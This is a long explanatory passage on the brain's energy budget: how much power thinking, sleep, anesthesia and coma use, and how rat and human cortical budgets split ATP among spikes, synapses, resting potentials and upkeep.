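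Glucose use can also rise faster than energy use. Theriault (2023) notes that active tissue sends some of the extra glucose through glycolysis alone, which yields little ATP. Faria-Pereira and Morais report that ATP production in the stimulated visual cortex rises by only 12% to 17%, from 11.1 to between 12.5 and 13.0 micromoles per gram per minute. If a task raises ATP production by 15% in regions that account for a fifth of the brain's power, the whole brain's ATP production rises by 3%, before subtracting the fall in the default mode network. So 5% is probably nearer the top of the range for the whole brain than the middle.

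Checking this directly is hard. Repeated whole-brain measurements on the same person differ by about 4% to 6%, as much as the effect itself, so researchers would need to average over many people. The imaging methods have their own blind spots:

- FDG-PET can't show whether a cell burned the glucose it took up or released it as lactate.
- Conventional FDG-PET gives one image per session, which adds up everything the brain did between the injection and the scan. A newer version follows glucose uptake with a resolution of less than a minute.
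- The fMRI signal isn't a measure of energy. It arises because blood flow increases more than oxygen use does, and researchers don't fully understand the link between the two. Most studies also report only the difference between two conditions, which leaves out the baseline.
- Neither method registers the small amount of ATP that brain tissue makes from amino acids.

"Rest" is also an odd baseline, since a person lying in a scanner with nothing to do will plan dinner or remember last week. The 5% is therefore a difference between directed and undirected thought. Making the task harder adds little more. In one simultaneous PET and fMRI experiment that Jamadar and colleagues describe, the link between glucose use and brain networks changed mostly when people switched from rest to an easy version of a task, and only slightly when they went from easy to hard.

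### Sleep, anesthesia and coma

Losing consciousness changes the brain's power use far more than thinking does. In deep non-REM sleep, the stage with slow brain waves and little dreaming, glucose or oxygen use falls by 25% to 40%, according to human and animal studies cited in *Spatial patterns of neuronal activity in rat cerebral cortex*. Light sleep lowers it less. *Sleep neuroimaging* reports that in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, energy use is about the same as in waking or higher.

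A recent MRI study, *Concurrent evaluation of cerebral oxygen metabolism and upper airway architecture*, found a much smaller effect. Oxygen use in healthy sleepers fell by 2.7% of the waking value with each deeper stage of non-REM sleep, or about 8% over all three stages. The study had few participants in the deeper stages, and it assumed that each stage lowers oxygen use by the same amount, so it may miss a steeper drop in the deepest stage. The PET result for deep sleep seems more reliable for now, because several groups found it in measurements of both glucose and oxygen use.

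Anesthesia has a larger effect. Alkire and colleagues scanned volunteers with PET before and during an infusion of the common anesthetic propofol that made them unresponsive. *Metabolic Profiles of Propofol and Fospropofol* reports that glucose use in the whole brain fell by 48% to 58%, with only small differences between regions.

Chen and Zhang give a fall of 60% for coma, but they cite a study of sleep by Buchsbaum and colleagues. *Mindsight*, a review of how doctors diagnose disorders of consciousness, puts metabolism in acute coma at 50% to 70% of normal. In the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no awareness, it is 40% to 50% and may fall to 30% to 40% over time. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* (Shulman and Rothman, 2019) gives 42% for the vegetative state and 55% for the minimally conscious state, in which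 patients show some signs of awareness.

| State | Share of waking energy use | Power, if 20 W awake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep non-REM sleep | 60–75% | 12–15 W | *Spatial patterns of neuronal activity* |
| Deep non-REM sleep, by MRI | about 92% | 18 W | *Concurrent evaluation* |
| Propofol anesthesia | 42–52% | 8–10 W | *Metabolic Profiles of Propofol* |
| Acute coma | 50–70% | 10–14 W | *Mindsight* |
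| Minimally conscious state | 55% | 11 W | Shulman and Rothman |
| Vegetative state | 40–50% | 8–10 W | *Mindsight* |

The last three rows are weak evidence of how much energy thinking uses, because these patients usually have brain damage. A destroyed neuron uses no energy, and the scan can't separate that loss from lower activity in the surviving neurons. Sleep and anesthesia are better evidence because energy use falls and then recovers in the same healthy brain.

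### How much of the power is fixed

Some of the brain's power follows its activity, and some would continue if every neuron fell silent. Fahmeed Hyder and colleagues (2013) separated the two by comparing states with different levels of activity. Their reasoning amounts to fitting a straight line:

energy use = fixed part + (cost per unit of activity × activity)

The slope shows how much energy use rises with signaling, and the energy use at zero activity is the fixed part. Experimenters can measure the low end of the line in rats by anesthetizing them until the cortex shows no electrical activity. Hyder and colleagues matched recordings of neural activity in rats to measured glucose use, in states from electrical silence to sensory stimulation. They then used the rat values to predict glucose use from human EEG recordings in several conditions, and the predictions fit PET measurements well.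 In the awake brain, signaling used about four times as much energy as everything else, a result that Karbowski (2014) also draws on in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*. The fixed part is therefore about a fifth of the total.

If 20% of the brain's waking energy use is fixed, a brain using 60% to 75% of its waking energy, as in deep sleep, would be signaling at 50% to 69% of its waking level. Under propofol, it would be signaling at 28% to 40%. These levels are plausible, since unconscious brains remain quite active.

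The method assumes that a unit of activity uses the same amount of energy in every state, and the same amount in people as in rats. It also assumes that the EEG tracks the activity that uses the energy. The assumption most likely to bias the result is that upkeep continues at full rate in a quiet brain. If cells also slow their repairs under anesthesia, that drop in energy use is counted as reduced signaling, and the estimate of the fixed part is too small.

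Lennie estimated a much larger fixed share for the human cortex. In the experiments he relied on, blocking the sodium-potassium pump with a drug such as ouabain cuts energy use by about half, so he assigned the other half to work unrelated to signaling, such as moving materials along axons. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, likewise attribute only about half of the brain's energy use directly to information processing.

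Hyder estimates that a fifth of energy use is fixed and Lennie estimates a half, and the gap widens when both treat resting potentials the same way instead of disagreeing over whether they count as signaling. Hyder's fixed share includes the cost of maintaining resting voltage, because a silent neuron still has to maintain it. Lennie's excludes that cost, which he estimates separately at 38% of the cortex's energy use, leaving only 13% for spikes and their effects. If everything that continues without spikes counts as fixed, Lennie's fixed share is 87%, against Hyder's 20%.

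The definition does explain a good part of the spread among other budgets:

| Budget | Fixed share without resting potentials | Fixed share with resting potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Lennie, human cortex | about 50% | 87% |
| Faria-Pereira and Morais, rat gray matter | 25% | 40% |
| Jamadar and colleagues, human gray matter | 11% | 31% |

If 87% of the cortex's energy use were fixed, stopping every spike would lower the total by only 13%. But the anesthetic propofol lowers it by about half in nearly all regions, without stopping every spike. Maintaining the resting voltage may take much less energy under anesthesia, Lennie's estimate for spikes may be too low, or both. Lennie calls his estimate for resting potentials less firm than his others, and *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) puts the corresponding share in rats at only 13%. His figure for spikes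 is also uncertain, because he gets it by subtracting the resting potentials from the pump's share. Published values for the pump's share run from 40% to 60%, and at 40% almost nothing would be left for spikes.

A brain under propofol is still active, so the energy it uses, 42% to 52% of the waking rate, is a rough upper limit for the fixed part. (This limit would be too low if propofol also slows upkeep.) Hyder's 20% is below the limit, as are the 31% and 40% in the table and the 30% of glucose use that *Energetic cost of brain functional connectivity* (2013) estimated from PET and MRI scans of 54 volunteers. A fixed share of 20% to 40%, including resting potentials, fits the measurements better than Lennie's 87%.

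### What an hour of thought costs

Suppose someone with a 20 W brain spends an hour on a hard problem. If we attribute all the brain's energy use during that hour to the problem, the total is 20 watt-hours, or about 17 kilocalories (21 watt-hours with the 5% increase included). Counting only the increase gives 1 watt-hour, or a little under 1 kilocalorie. For a brain that releases 15 to 16 W, both figures are about a quarter smaller, but the first is still 20 times the second.

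The extra energy attributed to an hour of thought also depends on what the person would otherwise have been doing. The hour uses 6 to 9 watt-hours more than an hour of deep sleep, when the brain uses 12 to 15 W, and 11 to 13 watt-hours more than an hour under propofol. The 1 watt-hour figure leaves out the energy needed to be awake.

The argument for counting the brain's average power as the power used for thinking is that much of its resting activity may be part of thinking. Raichle bases this argument on how little information the brain receives. About 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, but only about a million leave through the optic nerve, and about ten thousand arrive at the input layer of the visual cortex. In that layer, fewer than 10% of the synapses carry signals from the eye. The brain has to fill in the rest from information it already holds, and Raichle thinks its constant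 internal activity does this. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist, similarly told Quanta Magazine that he suspects most of the brain's baseline energy use goes toward prediction.

Shulman and Rothman object to the way imaging studies subtract the brain's resting activity from its activity during a task. The subtraction treats resting activity as if it supported no mental process, although it is roughly ten times as large as the increments that remain. A brain with only the 1 W increment couldn't solve the problem or do any other mental work. Shulman and Rothman argue for using the total, because in anesthesia and coma it tracks a person's state of consciousness better than the differences do.

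The brain also can't think for long without upkeep. A neuron lasts for decades, but its membrane proteins last for minutes to weeks, so the cell is always rebuilding itself. Engl and colleagues blocked upkeep processes one at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main kinds of filament in the cell's skeleton took 25% and 22% of the oxygen, and making lipids took 18%. These shares are probably lower in an awake adult brain, which does more signaling than a slice.

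However, the person would have used nearly all of that energy anyway. Watching television instead of working on the problem would have used only about 1 watt-hour less. The resting activity is also probably not all thought, since its large-scale patterns persist in sleep and under anesthesia. And the brain does other jobs during the hour, such as regulating temperature, breathing and blood sugar. The 20 watt-hours include the energy for those jobs, so the average figure is better read as an upper limit on what the thinking used.

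The marginal figure is the right one for someone deciding whether to concentrate for another hour. If concentrating raises the brain's power use by 5%, 20 days of uninterrupted concentration would use as much extra energy as the resting brain uses in a day. The average figure shows how much power it takes to run a brain that can solve the problem at all. Estimates of the energy a person uses per word written can differ by a factor of 20 depending on which figure is used.

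## Energy budgets for rat gray matter and the cell experiments that revised them

Comparing a brain's power use when awake with its use in sleep or under anesthesia separates the power that depends on activity from the rest, but can't show how the activity-dependent part is split between spikes and synapses. Researchers estimate that split by counting ions, and most follow the method Attwell and Laughlin published in 2001 in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*.

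Attwell and Laughlin described one typical neuron in the rodent cortex. They calculated how much ATP it uses for a spike, for the transmitter the spike releases, and for maintaining its resting voltage. They then multiplied by the number of spikes per second and the number of neurons per gram. They treated all neurons as identical and all synapses as excitatory, because about 90% of the synapses in the cortex release glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. They took their numbers from published experiments, mostly on rodents, and used data from other parts of the brain where the data for the cortex were poor.

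### The sodium in one spike

A cell membrane stores electric charge, like a capacitor, so changing its voltage takes a certain number of ions. The minimum charge is the area of the membrane times its capacitance per unit area times the change in voltage. Attwell and Laughlin applied this to each part of the neuron:

1. The axon is 4 cm long, counting its branches in gray matter, and 0.3 micrometers thick, so its membrane has an area of 0.000377 square centimeters. At 1 microfarad per square centimeter, a swing of 100 millivolts takes 37.7 picocoulombs of charge, or 236 million sodium ions.
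2. The cell body, a sphere 25 micrometers across, takes 12 million ions.
3. The dendrites are three times as thick as the axon and a ninth as long. Their voltage changes by only about 50 millivolts, so they take 39 million ions.
4. The theoretical minimum for the whole neuron is therefore 288 million ions.
5. Some of the sodium that enters is wasted. Multiplying by four to allow for this gives 1.15 billion ions.
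6. The sodium-potassium pump removes three sodium ions per ATP, so a spike costs 384 million ATP.

The wasted sodium in the fifth step enters while potassium is already flowing out, so the two currents cancel. The neuroscientist Michael Häusser compared this to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same time" in The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy*.

The factor of four came from a 1975 estimate by the physiologist Alan Hodgkin for the squid giant axon. Attwell and Laughlin compared their result with computer simulations of two rodent neurons, which gave 330 million and 540 million ATP per spike. The agreement was weaker support for the factor than it seemed, because simulations also need values for the sodium and potassium currents. Attwell and Laughlin warned that the currents in very thin axons, which account for 82% of the energy in their spike estimate, might differ from those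 in thicker ones.

### Synapses, resting potentials and the total

When a spike arrives at a synapse, it may release a vesicle, a small packet holding about 4,000 molecules of glutamate. The glutamate opens channels that let sodium into the receiving neuron. At one well-studied synapse in the cerebellum, a vesicle opens 15 fast channels for about a millisecond each. Each channel has a conductance of 11.6 picosiemens, two thirds of it for sodium. With a driving force of 120 millivolts, 87,000 sodium ions enter per vesicle.

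Estimates for synapses in the cortex ranged from 140,000 to almost 1.9 million sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin settled on 200,000, giving more weight to the better measurements from elsewhere in the brain. They added 210,000 for NMDA receptors, a slower type of channel that also admits calcium. Pumping out this sodium takes 137,000 ATP molecules.

The remaining costs of a vesicle are much smaller:

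- 12,000 ATP to remove the calcium that triggers its release
- 11,000 ATP to recapture the glutamate, process it and repack it
- 3,000 ATP for chemical signals inside the receiving neuron
- about 800 ATP to fuse the vesicle with the cell membrane and retrieve it afterwards

The total is 164,000 ATP per vesicle. Recycling the glutamate takes only a small share of this energy because roughly 100 ions enter the receiving neuron for every glutamate molecule released.

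Each spike reaches about 8,000 release sites, but most of them release nothing. In cortical neurons near body temperature, the probability of release is 0.5 to 0.64 when spikes are rare, and it can fall by more than half at rates above 5 spikes per second. Attwell and Laughlin used 0.25. At that probability, a spike releases 2,000 vesicles, and this uses 328 million ATP, slightly less than the spike itself.

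The estimate of the energy needed to maintain the resting potential is based on the membrane's electrical resistance, which is lower when the membrane is leakier. A neuron with a resistance of 200 megohms uses 342 million ATP molecules per second to pump out the sodium that leaks in. The glial cell that goes with each neuron uses another 102 million per second.

At 4 spikes per second, the neuron and its glial cell use 4 × (384 + 328) + 444 = 3,292 million ATP per second. Spikes use 47% of this, the currents and signals in receiving neurons 34%, and resting potentials 13%. Calcium entry at the release sites and transmitter recycling use about 3% each. A 1975 estimate based on the heat that nerves give off put the share of spikes at only 0.3% to 3%.

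### What the match with measured metabolism tests

At 92 million neurons per gram, the budget comes to 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of gray matter per minute. Measured glucose use in different areas of the rat cortex corresponds to 33 to 50 micromoles. That includes the tissue's upkeep, so Attwell and Laughlin added 10 micromoles to the budget to cover it. They inferred this amount from the whole brain, which normally uses 21 micromoles, and roughly half as much in coma or when a drug blocks the sodium-potassium pump. The total of 40 falls in the middle of the measured range.

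This is good evidence that signaling accounts for much of the energy use of gray matter, because a calculation that starts from membrane areas and channel conductances could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison can also expose a bad assumption. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, calculated that if the long, thin axons of the cerebellum's granule cells leaked as much per unit area as the cell bodies, signaling alone would take 44.9 micromoles in the cerebellar cortex, more than twice the measured total of 20.5.

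But the match is weak evidence for the individual shares of energy, because only their sum is compared with a measurement. If spikes used half as much energy and synapses used correspondingly more, the total would fit equally well.

The fit also depends on choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the firing rate. Average rates in freely moving rats ranged from 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, depending on the study and the brain area. Attwell and Laughlin used the top rate because the animals had little to stimulate them in the laboratory. At 1.5 spikes per second, signaling would use only about 14 micromoles, and the total with upkeep would be 24, well below the measured range.

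Attwell and Laughlin's budget fits the glucose data well but the oxygen data rather badly. They compared their result with oxygen use in the cortex of awake rats, which was 600 mL per 100 g per hour. Their budget for signaling predicted 670 mL, which they considered similar, but they made this comparison before adding upkeep. With upkeep, the prediction rises to about 900 mL, about 50% more than the measured value.

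### How much sodium enters a mammalian axon

Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, tested the factor of four in rats. Mossy fibers are the thin axons of granule cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. They recorded the shape of the spike as it traveled down the axon and measured the currents that produced it. They also rebuilt the spike in a computer model from the measured sodium, potassium and calcium currents, according to ModelDB's *Action potential reconstitution from measured current waveforms (Alle et al. 2009)*.

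Sodium entry in mossy fibers was only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum. The sodium and potassium currents hardly overlapped, because the first died away quickly and the second started late. Mossy fibers have no myelin, so myelin can't explain their efficiency, although Faria-Pereira and Morais attribute the efficiency of vertebrate spikes to myelinated axons. Temperature may be a better explanation. In *Properties of cortical axons for energy efficient cortical action potentials*, Yu (2012) reports from computer models that warm bodies are a critical reason why spikes take less energy in mammals and birds than in cold-blooded animals.

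In *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating*, Hu, Roth and colleagues (2018) studied basket cells, inhibitory neurons that fire very brief spikes at high rates, at 34 to 37°C. A brief spike needs a strong potassium current to end it, so researchers expected that current to overlap a lot with the sodium current. The team recorded spikes in the axon, pulled off a small patch of its membrane, and replayed the recorded voltage to the patch while measuring the current. They then divided the total sodium that entered by the amount that entered before the spike's peak, because sodium that enters later does not raise the voltage.

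The median ratio in 34 recordings was 1.6. It fell with age, from 2.3 in one axon from an 18-day-old animal to 1.3 in one from a 38-day-old. Because 25 of the recordings came from animals 21 days old or younger, the ratio in adults is probably below 1.6. A second method, which compared the sodium charge with the charge needed to change the membrane's voltage, gave 1.46 in eight axons.

Other neurons differ a good deal, according to results collected by Howarth and colleagues and Hu and colleagues:

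| Neuron | Sodium entry relative to the minimum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon | about 4 | Recordings |
| Layer 5 pyramidal neuron (cortex), axon | 1.8–2.3 | Recordings |
| Purkinje cell (cerebellum) | 2 | Recordings |
| Basket cell (hippocampus), axon | 1.6 | Recordings |
| CA1 pyramidal neuron (hippocampus) | 1.6 | Recordings |
| Mossy fiber (hippocampus), axon | 1.3 | Recordings |
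| Pyramidal neuron (cortex), cell body | 1.24 | Recordings |
| Granule cell (cerebellum) | 1.04 | Computer model |

The least certain value is the lowest, which comes from *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (2010). Howarth and colleagues advise caution because the underlying model's developers adapted it to the rat from a model of a turtle neuron and sped up its channels fivefold to correct for temperature.

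The ratio can also vary within a single neuron. *The energy cost of action potential propagation in dopamine neurons* (2013) modeled these cells and found more overlap in the far branches of the axon than near the cell body. Successive spikes can also use different amounts of energy. In the basket cells, spike height fell from 86 to 59 millivolts over a rapid train, and much less sodium entered with the last spike than with the first.

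All the mammalian recordings come from rodent tissue outside the living animal, and they cover only a few cell types. But they consistently indicate that the squid's factor of four is too high for mammals. The right value for a typical cortical axon is less clear.

### Why synapses overtook spikes

Howarth and colleagues recalculated the budget with a factor of 1.24, which Carter and Bean had measured in cortical pyramidal neurons in 2009. This lowers the ATP used per spike from 384 million to 119 million molecules, or from 38 to 12 picojoules at the energy per ATP measured in rat brain. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* (Burroni, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) quotes the 119 million figure as background for its network model.

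The table shows both budgets in millions of ATP per neuron per second, at 4 spikes per second:

| Item | 2001 budget | Share | 2012 budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 1,540 | 47% | 476 | 21% |
| Currents and signals in receiving neurons | 1,120 | 34% | 1,120 | 50% |
| Resting potentials | 444 | 13% | 444 | 20% |
| Calcium entry and vesicle release | 102 | 3% | 102 | 5% |
| Transmitter recycling | 88 | 3% | 88 | 4% |
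| Total signaling | 3,290 | 100% | 2,230 | 100% |

Only the estimate of the energy used by spikes was lowered. This reduced the total, so the other shares rose, even though nobody had found that synapses use more energy than Attwell and Laughlin thought.

The estimate for signaling falls by about a third, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. The tissue's total energy use doesn't have to fall too, because it is measured. If spikes use less of that total, something else must use more, and upkeep is the obvious candidate because its energy use is poorly known. Howarth and colleagues consider shares for upkeep from 25% to 50% of the total. These give totals from 27.2 to 40.7 micromoles, so the revised budget can still reach the measured range of 33 to 50.

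The lower total, 27.2, falls short of the glucose data but almost exactly matches the oxygen data that Attwell and Laughlin used, which correspond to about 27 micromoles. The match is weak evidence for the total, because Howarth and colleagues assumed that upkeep uses a third as much energy as signaling.

Firing rate affects the energy estimate at least as much as the correction for squid axons does. Howarth and colleagues cite recordings from the rodent cortex that averaged 3.8 spikes per second in sleep and 7.8 while the animal ran through a textured environment. If the energy per spike stays the same, signaling takes about 20 micromoles at the lower rate and 36 at the higher one. The real difference may be smaller, because synapses tend to release fewer vesicles per spike at high rates.

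The factor of 1.24 comes from cell bodies, although a spike uses most of its energy in the axon. With the values for layer 5 axons, 1.8 to 2.3, a spike uses 173 to 221 million ATP, and spikes take 28% to 33% of signaling energy. Currents in receiving neurons still take more, 42% to 46%, so the new ranking stays the same. The factor would have to reach about 2.9 for the two shares to be equal, and none of the mammalian recordings above is that high.

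The estimate for synapses is less certain. The budget implies about 740 billion synapses per cubic centimeter, while Karbowski lists 1,050 billion for the mouse and 300 billion for the rat. With the rat's figure and the same number of neurons, the energy used by currents in receiving neurons falls to 457 million ATP per second, slightly below the 476 million for spikes. The rat's cortex may also have fewer neurons per gram, which would restore some of the difference. The estimate of sodium entry per vesicle is uncertain too, because the data for the cortex vary more than tenfold. Synapses are probably the largest item in the budget, but the evidence that spikes use less energy than first estimated is much firmer than the evidence for the 50% figure.

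The location of mitochondria, which make most of the ATP, offers a rough check on the estimated shares of energy use. In the visual cortex, 62% of mitochondria are in dendrites, 36% in axons and their terminals, and 2% in glia. Attwell and Laughlin predicted that these parts use 53%, 42% and 5% of the energy. The same calculation for the revised budget gives about 69%, 23% and 8%. The mitochondrial shares for dendrites and axons lie between the two predictions, and the share for glia is below both. The comparison doesn't clearly favor either budget, but it suggests that the revised one may assign too little energy to axons and terminals.

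At least one broader conclusion from 2001 still holds under the revised budget: neurons can represent information with less energy if a few are active for each condition instead of one. Attwell and Laughlin asked how a group of neurons could represent 100 different conditions using the least energy. With one neuron per condition, the group needs 100 neurons. With two active at once, 15 neurons are enough, because there are 105 ways to choose two out of 15. Having fewer neurons reduces the energy used on resting potentials, but activating more of them at once increases the energy used on signaling. In the original budget, an active neuron used an extra 6.4 times its resting energy, and two out of 15 was the most efficient arrangement. The revised budget lowers the multiple to about 4, which makes three out of 10 slightly more efficient. Under both budgets, the best arrangement uses roughly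 a quarter of the energy needed with one neuron per condition.

### The cost of keeping vesicles ready

Attwell and Laughlin had little evidence for their estimate of the energy used to release and retrieve a vesicle. They assumed that about 400 protein molecules take part in retrieval and that each uses one ATP, and they allowed a similar amount for release. Together these steps make up 0.5% of the total energy they estimated per vesicle.

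Later experiments suggest that this estimate is too low. In 2014, Rangaraju and colleagues used a light-emitting sensor to follow ATP in the nerve terminals of cultured hippocampal neurons. They found that vesicle cycling was the main reason active terminals needed more ATP. A terminal held around a million free ATP molecules, but vesicle release and retrieval were still impaired soon after the researchers interrupted ATP production.

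Vesicles also use energy at rest. A pump in the vesicle's wall uses ATP to push protons inside, and transporter proteins use the outward flow of protons to load the transmitter. Pulido and Ryan (2021), in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden*, found that protons keep leaking out through the transporters, even when the vesicles aren't taking part in release. Replacing these protons accounted for up to 44% of the energy use of resting terminals. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Neurons Consume So Much Fuel Even When at Rest*, Ryan suspects that the transporters change shape very easily, which allows fast reloading but also lets random thermal motion trigger the change.

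The 44% is a share of the energy a resting terminal uses, so it can't go into a budget for the whole tissue without an absolute figure. Attwell and Laughlin considered a leak of this kind, estimated that it would add 3% to the energy used for each vesicle, and left it out. At 4 spikes per second, their estimate comes to about 36 million ATP per neuron per second, less than 2% of the energy used for signaling in the revised budget. The leak would have to be 13 times as large to use as much energy as spikes. The experiments make a larger leak plausible, and it would help explain the many mitochondria in axons and terminals, but they don't establish its size for the cortex.

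Recent estimates of how much energy axons and terminals use still differ. *Enhanced axonal mitochondrial motility and neural activity-induced energy deficits destabilize synaptic transmission* (2026) estimates that a vesicle cycle uses more than 20,000 ATP molecules. That estimate may not be independent, since the 2001 budget's figures for calcium removal and glutamate recycling add up to 23,000. The paper also attributes 55% of neurons' ATP use to axons, more than twice their share in the revised budget. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that resting potentials and vesicle cycling use 70% to 80% of the brain's energy. In the revised budget, they use less than a third of signaling energy, even if all transmitter recycling is counted as vesicle cycling.

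Cultured neurons are an imperfect guide to the living brain. Faria-Pereira and Morais point out that experimenters have bathed them in 30 millimolar glucose, while a rodent's brain contains about 1 millimolar. The excess may push terminals to make more of their ATP by glycolysis than they normally would. Results from other preparations suggest that ATP supply doesn't always keep up with demand. *Presynaptic ATP Decreases During Physiological‐Like Activity in Neurons Tuned for High‐Frequency Transmission* (2025) found that ATP fell in two kinds of large terminal, in the cerebellum and the brain stem, when they fired in lifelike patterns. These terminals are convenient to study because they are large, but they work at much higher rates than a typical synapse in the cortex.

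### Inhibitory synapses and astrocytes

Both budgets treat all synapses in the cortex as excitatory. The usual defense is that inhibitory synapses use little energy. They work mainly by letting in chloride, which is close to equilibrium at the resting voltage, so little of it moves. Howarth and colleagues estimated that restoring a chloride gradient takes under 1% of the energy needed for an equivalent change in sodium. If inhibitory synapses used no energy on chloride, the total in the 2001 budget would fall by only 3%.

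Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, think this underestimates the cost. Inhibitory and excitatory inputs often arrive together, and the excitatory input raises the neuron's voltage, which drives more chloride into the cell. They also propose that some GABA-A receptors, the channels behind most fast inhibition, break down ATP themselves.

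The objection about chloride is sound, though its effect on the total is unknown. The proposal about receptors is much more speculative. The evidence for it includes experiments in which chemicals resembling part of the ATP molecule weakened the receptors under certain conditions, and the observation that inhibitory neurons are especially vulnerable when oxygen or glucose runs short. That vulnerability could have other causes, such as the neurons' high firing rates. There is no measurement of ATP use per inhibitory event that could go into a budget.

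Even if inhibitory synapses use little energy, inhibitory neurons may use a lot, because they fire spikes and receive excitatory input like other neurons. Howarth and colleagues estimate that these neurons use a quarter of the signaling energy in the cerebellar cortex.

Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, may also use energy that the budgets miss. Each spike releases potassium into the space around the neuron. According to *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+* (Hertz, Xu and colleagues, 2013), astrocytes first take up most of it with their own sodium-potassium pumps, then release it, and the neurons pump it back in. This potassium is therefore pumped twice, but the budgets largely count only the neuron's pump. Hertz and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why the revised budget falls short of measured energy use.

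Budgets for individual cell types would settle some of these questions. Howarth and colleagues built one for the cerebellar cortex, and its shares look quite different: 54% for resting potentials, 22% for currents and signals in receiving neurons, and 17% for spikes. This is mainly because there are so many granule cells, which use 67% of the signaling energy and spend most of it keeping their long axons at the resting voltage. Howarth and colleagues didn't have enough data to build such a budget for the cerebral cortex, so the shares for that region still describe a single average neuron.

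## Energy budgets for the human cortex

Most of the cell measurements behind the rat budget have no human counterpart. To build a budget for the human cortex, researchers have to start from a rodent neuron, adjust it to human anatomy, and fit the result to the energy the human cortex uses. Three influential budgets of this kind start from similar amounts of energy but differ in how often neurons fire and what the energy is used for.

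### A firing rate from leftover energy

Lennie assumed that a human cortical neuron differs from a rat's mainly in length. Across mammals, about 100,000 neurons lie under each square millimeter of cortical surface. The human cortex is thicker, so its neurons are further apart, and their axons and dendrites are longer but no thicker. On this assumption, the average human neuron has 100 mm of axon within gray matter, 10 mm of dendrite and 17,500 synapses. The axon and dendrite lengths are 2.5 times those in rodents.

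Everything else about the cell came from rodents. Lennie took the ATP used per vesicle and per area of membrane from the 2001 rat budget and scaled them up to the human neuron. If half the synapses release a vesicle when a spike arrives, the currents in the receiving neurons use 1.2 billion ATP molecules. The spike itself uses 920 million, and releasing and recycling the transmitter uses 210 million. Lennie rounds the total to 2.4 billion, 3.3 times the rat figure. The sodium-potassium pump uses 2.2 billion of that.

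The next step was to work out how many such spikes the cortex can afford:

1. The cortex has 475 g of gray matter, which uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose, that makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP per minute.
2. The pump uses half of this, 1.7 × 10^21.
3. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and glia takes 1.3 × 10^21.
4. That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 ATP per minute for spikes and the synaptic currents they cause.
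5. Divided among 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, this is about 340 million ATP per neuron per second.
6. At 2.2 billion ATP per spike, each neuron can fire 0.16 times per second, or once every six seconds.

Lennie calculated this rate from the energy budget, not from recordings of neurons, so it can't be used to check the budget. Multiplying 0.16 by the energy per spike only gives back the energy that was left in step 4.

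That leftover is a small difference between two large numbers, which makes the rate very sensitive to both. Lennie's supplement recalculates it with other plausible values:

| Changed assumption | Spikes per neuron per second |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Pump uses 40% of the ATP | 0.02 |
| Pump uses 60% of the ATP | 0.30 |
| Cortex uses 0.60 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute | 0.51 |
| Axons and dendrites are 25% thicker than in rodents | 0.26 |
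| Cortex has half as many neurons per cubic millimeter | 0.23 |
| 20% of synapses fail to release a vesicle | 0.12 |
| 80% of synapses fail to release a vesicle | 0.24 |
| All axons in gray matter have myelin | 0.18 |
| Five favorable values at once | 0.94 |

Varying the pump's share alone changes the rate fifteenfold, though most rows fit Lennie's conclusion that no single uncertainty has a large effect. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the human cortex uses 240 micromoles of glucose per minute, against Lennie's 190. Putting the higher figure into step 1 and changing nothing else doubles the rate, to 0.34. By contrast, replacing the squid value for wasted sodium with Howarth's mammalian value raises the rate only to about 0.22, because the budget leaves so little energy for spikes.

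Lennie concluded from the low rate that, if a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex can support one in only 1 of every 312 neurons at a time, with all the others silent. Lennie also suggested that attention exists partly to ration energy among tasks. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. With the favorable values, that limit rises to 3.1 spikes per second.

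*Energetics of the brain and AI* gives the second ceiling, 3.1 spikes per second, as the limit that the brain's metabolism sets on neural firing, and calls it probably optimistic. It is optimistic only if Lennie's other assumptions are roughly right. One of them, the large share of energy assigned to resting potentials, is hard to reconcile with how far energy use falls under anesthesia.

### Counting transmitter as well as energy

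In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018) also built a budget from the properties of single cells. They used human anatomical and electrical data where they could, but much of the biophysics still came from animal experiments. They checked the totals for gray and white matter against glucose use measured with PET, and compared the budget with results from carbon-13 magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which can show how fast neurons recycle their neurotransmitter.

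For this measurement, a person receives glucose labeled with carbon-13, a harmless form of carbon that the scanner can detect. *Multinuclear Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy at Ultra-High-Field* describes where the label goes. Brain cells break the glucose down, and part of it becomes glutamate. After a neuron releases glutamate at a synapse, astrocytes take it up and turn it into glutamine, which only they can make. How quickly the label appears in glutamine therefore indicates how much glutamate neurons are releasing.

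Converting that into a firing rate takes one more division:

signals per second = glutamate recycled per second ÷ (neurons × glutamate released per spike)

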